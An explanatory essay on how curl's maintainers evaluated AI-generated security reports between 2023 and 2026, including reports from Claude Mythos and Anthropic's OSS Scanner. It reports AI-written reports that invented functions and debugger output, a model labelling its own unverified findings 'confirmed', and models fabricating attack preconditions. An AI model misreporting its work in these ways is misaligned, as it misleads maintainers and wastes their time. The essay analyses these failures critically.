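Unlike errors that testers plant in a document, the faults in working software aren't known in advance, so judging an AI-written bug report takes someone who can check it against the code. The maintainers of curl have checked well over a thousand reports this way, and since late 2023 a growing share of those reports has come from language models.

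curl is a free program that transfers data to and from internet addresses, and other programs can do the same through its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project nearly thirty years ago and still leads it. The code runs to about 176,000 lines of C, and he estimates that phones, cars, televisions, servers and other devices hold some thirty billion copies of it.

### How the team checks a claim

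A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use to do harm. In 2025, curl's security team had seven members. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four of them worked on each report, and that each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it.

The curl team's questions about security reports are older than AI-written reports. Stenberg (2017) listed them in *The life of a curl security bug*. The team asks whether the reported problem is a bug, whether the documentation already describes it, and, if it is a bug, whether somebody could abuse it. If somebody could, the team grades the bug LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL, fixes it and gives it a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

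This puts them in a better position than the specialists in *DeepFact*, because they maintain the code and can run it to see whether it does what the reporter says. They aren't neutral, though, because each confirmed vulnerability means they have to write an advisory and curl's users have to install an update. The main safeguard is curl's disclosure policy, which commits the team to publishing every report, including rejected ones, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

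### Faults that weren't in the code

The curl project began paying rewards for real vulnerabilities in 2019. Stenberg, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, counted 415 reports under this scheme by about the start of 2024. The team had confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities, and another 77 (19%) were mostly ordinary bugs. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine. In February 2026, Stenberg put the rate at one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

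Language models surely caused some of this decline, but the obviously AI-generated reports can't explain most of it. They made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025, and removing them would have raised the confirmed share only from 5% to about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had helped write many of the other bad reports. The 5% is a rough figure because two reports a week for half a year is only about 50, of which two or three would have been genuine.

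One false report from May 2025 looked like the work of an expert. It described an attack on curl 8.13.0 through "stream dependency cycles" in HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a demonstration, setup instructions, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg told a conference of open-source developers he had wasted far too much time on the report.

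The title also looks wrong. Stream dependencies belong to HTTP/2, where a client could rank its transfers by making one depend on another, and the final HTTP/3 standard dropped them. The report therefore described a function that curl didn't have and a feature that HTTP/3 didn't have, although both would be ordinary in software of this kind.

An expert's first impression was a poor guide to whether a report was correct. On 28 December 2023 Stenberg received a report that curl's code for the WebSocket protocol contained a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was well written and proposed a fix. "It did not stand out as wrong or bad to me," Stenberg wrote afterwards. Nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times without finding the overflow, and after some unhelpful replies from the reporter he closed the case that afternoon.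 He might well have approved the report if somebody had asked him to rate it without opening the code.

These failures involved both a model and a person who hadn't checked its output. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the team had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (Willison, 2025). But by February 2026 he had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that compilers, code analysers and security audits had missed. According to Brockmeier, he said in his conference talk that month that the tools were particularly good at finding places where code didn't match a comment or a specification, a job that bores people.

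### The recovery in spring 2026

curl ended the rewards at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had used before, on 1 March, and from then on the reports were different. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that almost every report now used AI and that most were of very high quality. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, and more of the remainder were real bugs than before.

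Ending the rewards changed who sent reports, which could have raised the percentage even if no model had improved. People hoping for up to $10,000 no longer had a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) noted that submissions had fallen sharply in February and wondered whether the move to GitHub had contributed.

But removing bad reports can't increase the number of real vulnerabilities found. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, so if the confirmed share had roughly tripled, the team was confirming about six times as many vulnerabilities per week. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), a single release in October fixed 22. Part of the increase may be due to more people searching, but they were evidently finding real faults. Around January, before the rewards ended, Stenberg, posting as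 bagder, had remarked that the reports were less stupid, although nearly everybody now wrote them with AI.

Tools had also begun to test their own claims. In *not a security issue*, Nesbitt (2026) describes running AI-assisted scanners on curl in May. One scanner flagged a function that might run out of memory if it received enough nested input. It then built a 150,000-line configuration file, ran curl on it and recorded the crash, whereas the HTTP/3 report a year earlier had included invented debugger output.

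This testing makes a report from 2026 more reliable but harder to interpret as evidence of comprehension. As with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the reader sees only what passed the check. A model that is wrong about nine in ten suspected faults can still produce excellent reports if it tests each one and discards those that fail. Maintainers benefit whether or not the model understands the code, but an engineer who asks the same model a question without letting it run anything shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

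### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public immediately. Someone with access ran it on curl, and on 6 May the curl team received a report listing five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) was amused by the word "confirmed" because the AI had confirmed the vulnerabilities itself.

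After several hours of work, the team agreed with one of the five and graded it LOW. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that libcurl's documentation already describes.

According to the report's methods note, every finding had been checked a second time against the source code. That check could show what the code does, but not whether the documentation warns programmers about it. The scan covered 178,000 lines from the two directories that hold curl's source. The documentation is in a third directory, so Mythos may never have opened it. If it didn't, the three errors are evidence of an incomplete search and little evidence of how well the model reads documentation. In either case, a programmer who trusted the word "confirmed" would have been misled.

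The rest of the report was better. It described about twenty bugs, most of which Mythos had not presented as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives. He thought the hype around the model was mainly marketing, because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes. But he conceded that those tools had come first and found the easy bugs.

The scan also missed faults. Later that month, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the June release, according to a post included in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Mythos had found one of them, and most of the other eleven were probably in the code it had scanned.

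### Forty-five claims in one email

In September a person at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a serious fault in curl. When a server cut off an upload in a particular way, curl could keep using memory it had already released. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team confirmed the fault within hours and graded it HIGH, the first at that level since 2023. The fault depends on the order in which several parts of the program release shared memory, so finding it required a long, non-obvious inference from the code. The report included a package that let the team reproduce the fault.

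The project had asked for the scans, and on 5 November the scanner sent it the first automated email, which listed 45 vulnerabilities. In *A gold ceremony to remember*, Stenberg gives the team's verdicts. The following table shows them alongside the verdicts on Mythos and on the 415 reports received by the start of 2024.

| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
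| Reports up to about the start of 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Of the four findings in the scanner's last column, three were not bugs and one stated the opposite of what was true. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five of the 45 (11%) were the vulnerabilities it had claimed.

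Earlier reporters had found a real problem in 141 of 415 cases (34%), and 64 of those 141 (45%) were vulnerabilities. Of the 41 real problems the scanner found, five (12%) were vulnerabilities. The scanner was far better than those reporters at finding something wrong with the code, but apparently worse at recognising which problems were security problems. The second comparison is less reliable than the first because researchers had removed many of the more serious faults by November 2026, so a larger share of those remaining was bound to be minor.

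The 11% also makes the scanner look less accurate than it was. The same email listed 23 further findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs. The team had not yet analysed these, but if all 23 turn out to be bugs, the scanner will have put 28 of its 68 findings (41%) in the right category. It had also graded 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities LOW and one MEDIUM, so for at least 35 of the 36 that were ordinary bugs, it was wrong by only one step, between the lowest grade of vulnerability and no vulnerability. By contrast, when curl offered rewards, reporters had tended to label everything critical.

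These figures can't reliably be attributed to a particular model because, as far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic has not officially said which model the scanner uses.

### Behaviour, promises and policy

Answering the team's three questions about a report requires different kinds of knowledge. Suppose the documentation of a library function tells programmers to keep a block of data in memory until the transfer ends. A scanner writes a small program that discards the data early, and the program crashes. The scanner's analysis of the code is correct, and the crash proves it. But the documentation doesn't guarantee that the function will work in that situation, so the crash isn't a fault in the library. The three rejected findings from Mythos were mistakes of this general kind, in which an accurate description of the code supports a false claim about the product.

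curl's policy states the principle. The project guarantees secure behaviour only "when the APIs are used as expected and documented" (an API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs). The policy adds that people may disagree about what the documentation means, and that the team sometimes ends up accepting such a report after all.

A bug that breaks one of curl's promises may still not count as a vulnerability under the project's policy. If a malicious server can make curl crash and do nothing worse, the team usually treats the crash as a bug, because such a server can already stall a transfer or flood the user with data, and applications have to cope with ordinary crashes anyway. Many other projects would call the same fault a denial-of-service vulnerability, and a security specialist might assume that curl does too. If a model applies that label to curl, the claim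 is ungrounded, even if every detail of the crash is right.

Nesbitt gives the best evidence that models can make this distinction when they have the relevant text. His scanners read the policy file in curl's repository and applied it. One of them produced the crash with the 150,000-line file and filed it as a quality bug, with the explanation that an attacker would need to control the user's configuration, which the policy excludes. It treated a small memory leak the same way. The policy gives a reason for each exclusion, which Nesbitt thinks lets a reader apply the rules to cases the list doesn't mention.

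His account is suggestive but informal. He doesn't say how many findings the scanners classed correctly or how curl's team would have judged them. He reports less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, but those were different projects. A proper test would be to run one scanner on curl with and without the policy file and compare both sets of labels with the team's verdicts. This would also help explain the November result, since the same file was in the repository that Anthropic's scanner examined.

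Nesbitt also noticed that the policy didn't stop the scanners from constantly flagging places where the code didn't do what the documentation said. Such a mismatch is a bug, but it is a vulnerability only if the documentation promised protection that somebody relied on. For example, a function that stops the program after an error, when its documentation says it returns an empty value, just has a bug. But if the documentation says that a function removes dangerous code from a web page, and it doesn't, users are exposed. A tool can spot both mismatches by comparing the documentation with the code, but telling them apart requires knowing the purpose of the documented behaviour.

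Other maintainers have met the same problem. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull describes reports of attacks that assume the attacker has already broken in. In one, an attacker who had obtained a web application's secret signing key could forge its signed data and do damage. This is true, but the software has to assume that the key is secret. In defnull's experience, models do this most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. The instruction may therefore be partly to blame, as it was when engineers demanded exact prices for Bulldog without supplying any data. A scanner built to report vulnerabilities has a similar incentive to present a bug as a vulnerability.

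### A threshold that moved

Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg confirms that the team had raised its bar for LOW severity since then. The policy's list of things that are not security issues has also grown, from sixteen categories when Nesbitt counted them in May to nineteen in the current version. In October 2026 Stenberg announced that he aimed to reject more reports of problems that hurt no actual users. He complained that AI models try strange combinations of options, which no real application would ever use, until something unexpected happens.

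This makes the 11% an unreliable guide to whether scanners are improving at classification. If the older standard had counted two more of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the scanner's confirmed share would have been 16%, the same as for reports in general that spring. The 91% depends much less on the threshold, because a finding reclassified from "vulnerability" to "bug" is still a real problem.

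The team was also receiving more than one report a day by May, and it stopped accepting reports for all of July so that its members could rest. Tired people with a long queue may be quicker to decide that something is just a bug. Since 26 October the team has asked reporters to submit anything they consider LOW or MEDIUM severity in public, where anyone can dispute the team's assessment.

Even before these changes, the people who knew curl best found it hard to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted that good reports still tended to describe ordinary bugs and, in several cases, unclear documentation. If curl's documentation was unclear, it is partly to blame for any misreading. A week later, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was just a bug.

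A model therefore makes a more serious error when it reports behaviour that the manual plainly describes than when it grades a real bug LOW and the team decides that the risk is slightly too small to count. In the first case it has failed to use an available specification, whereas in the second it has missed a boundary that the team itself has moved. Most of the scanner's errors in November seem to have been of the milder kind, while those of Mythos in May were mostly of the more serious kind.

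People also have these disagreements when no model is involved. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checked a server's certificate when the server's name began with a dot. Such names don't work in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would normally have needed access to the victim's own machine or network to exploit the bug. The team decided not to give it a CVE number. The person who had reported it appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE sided with curl. The argument was over whether the bug counted as a vulnerability, since Stenberg never disputed that the code had accepted certificates it should have rejected.
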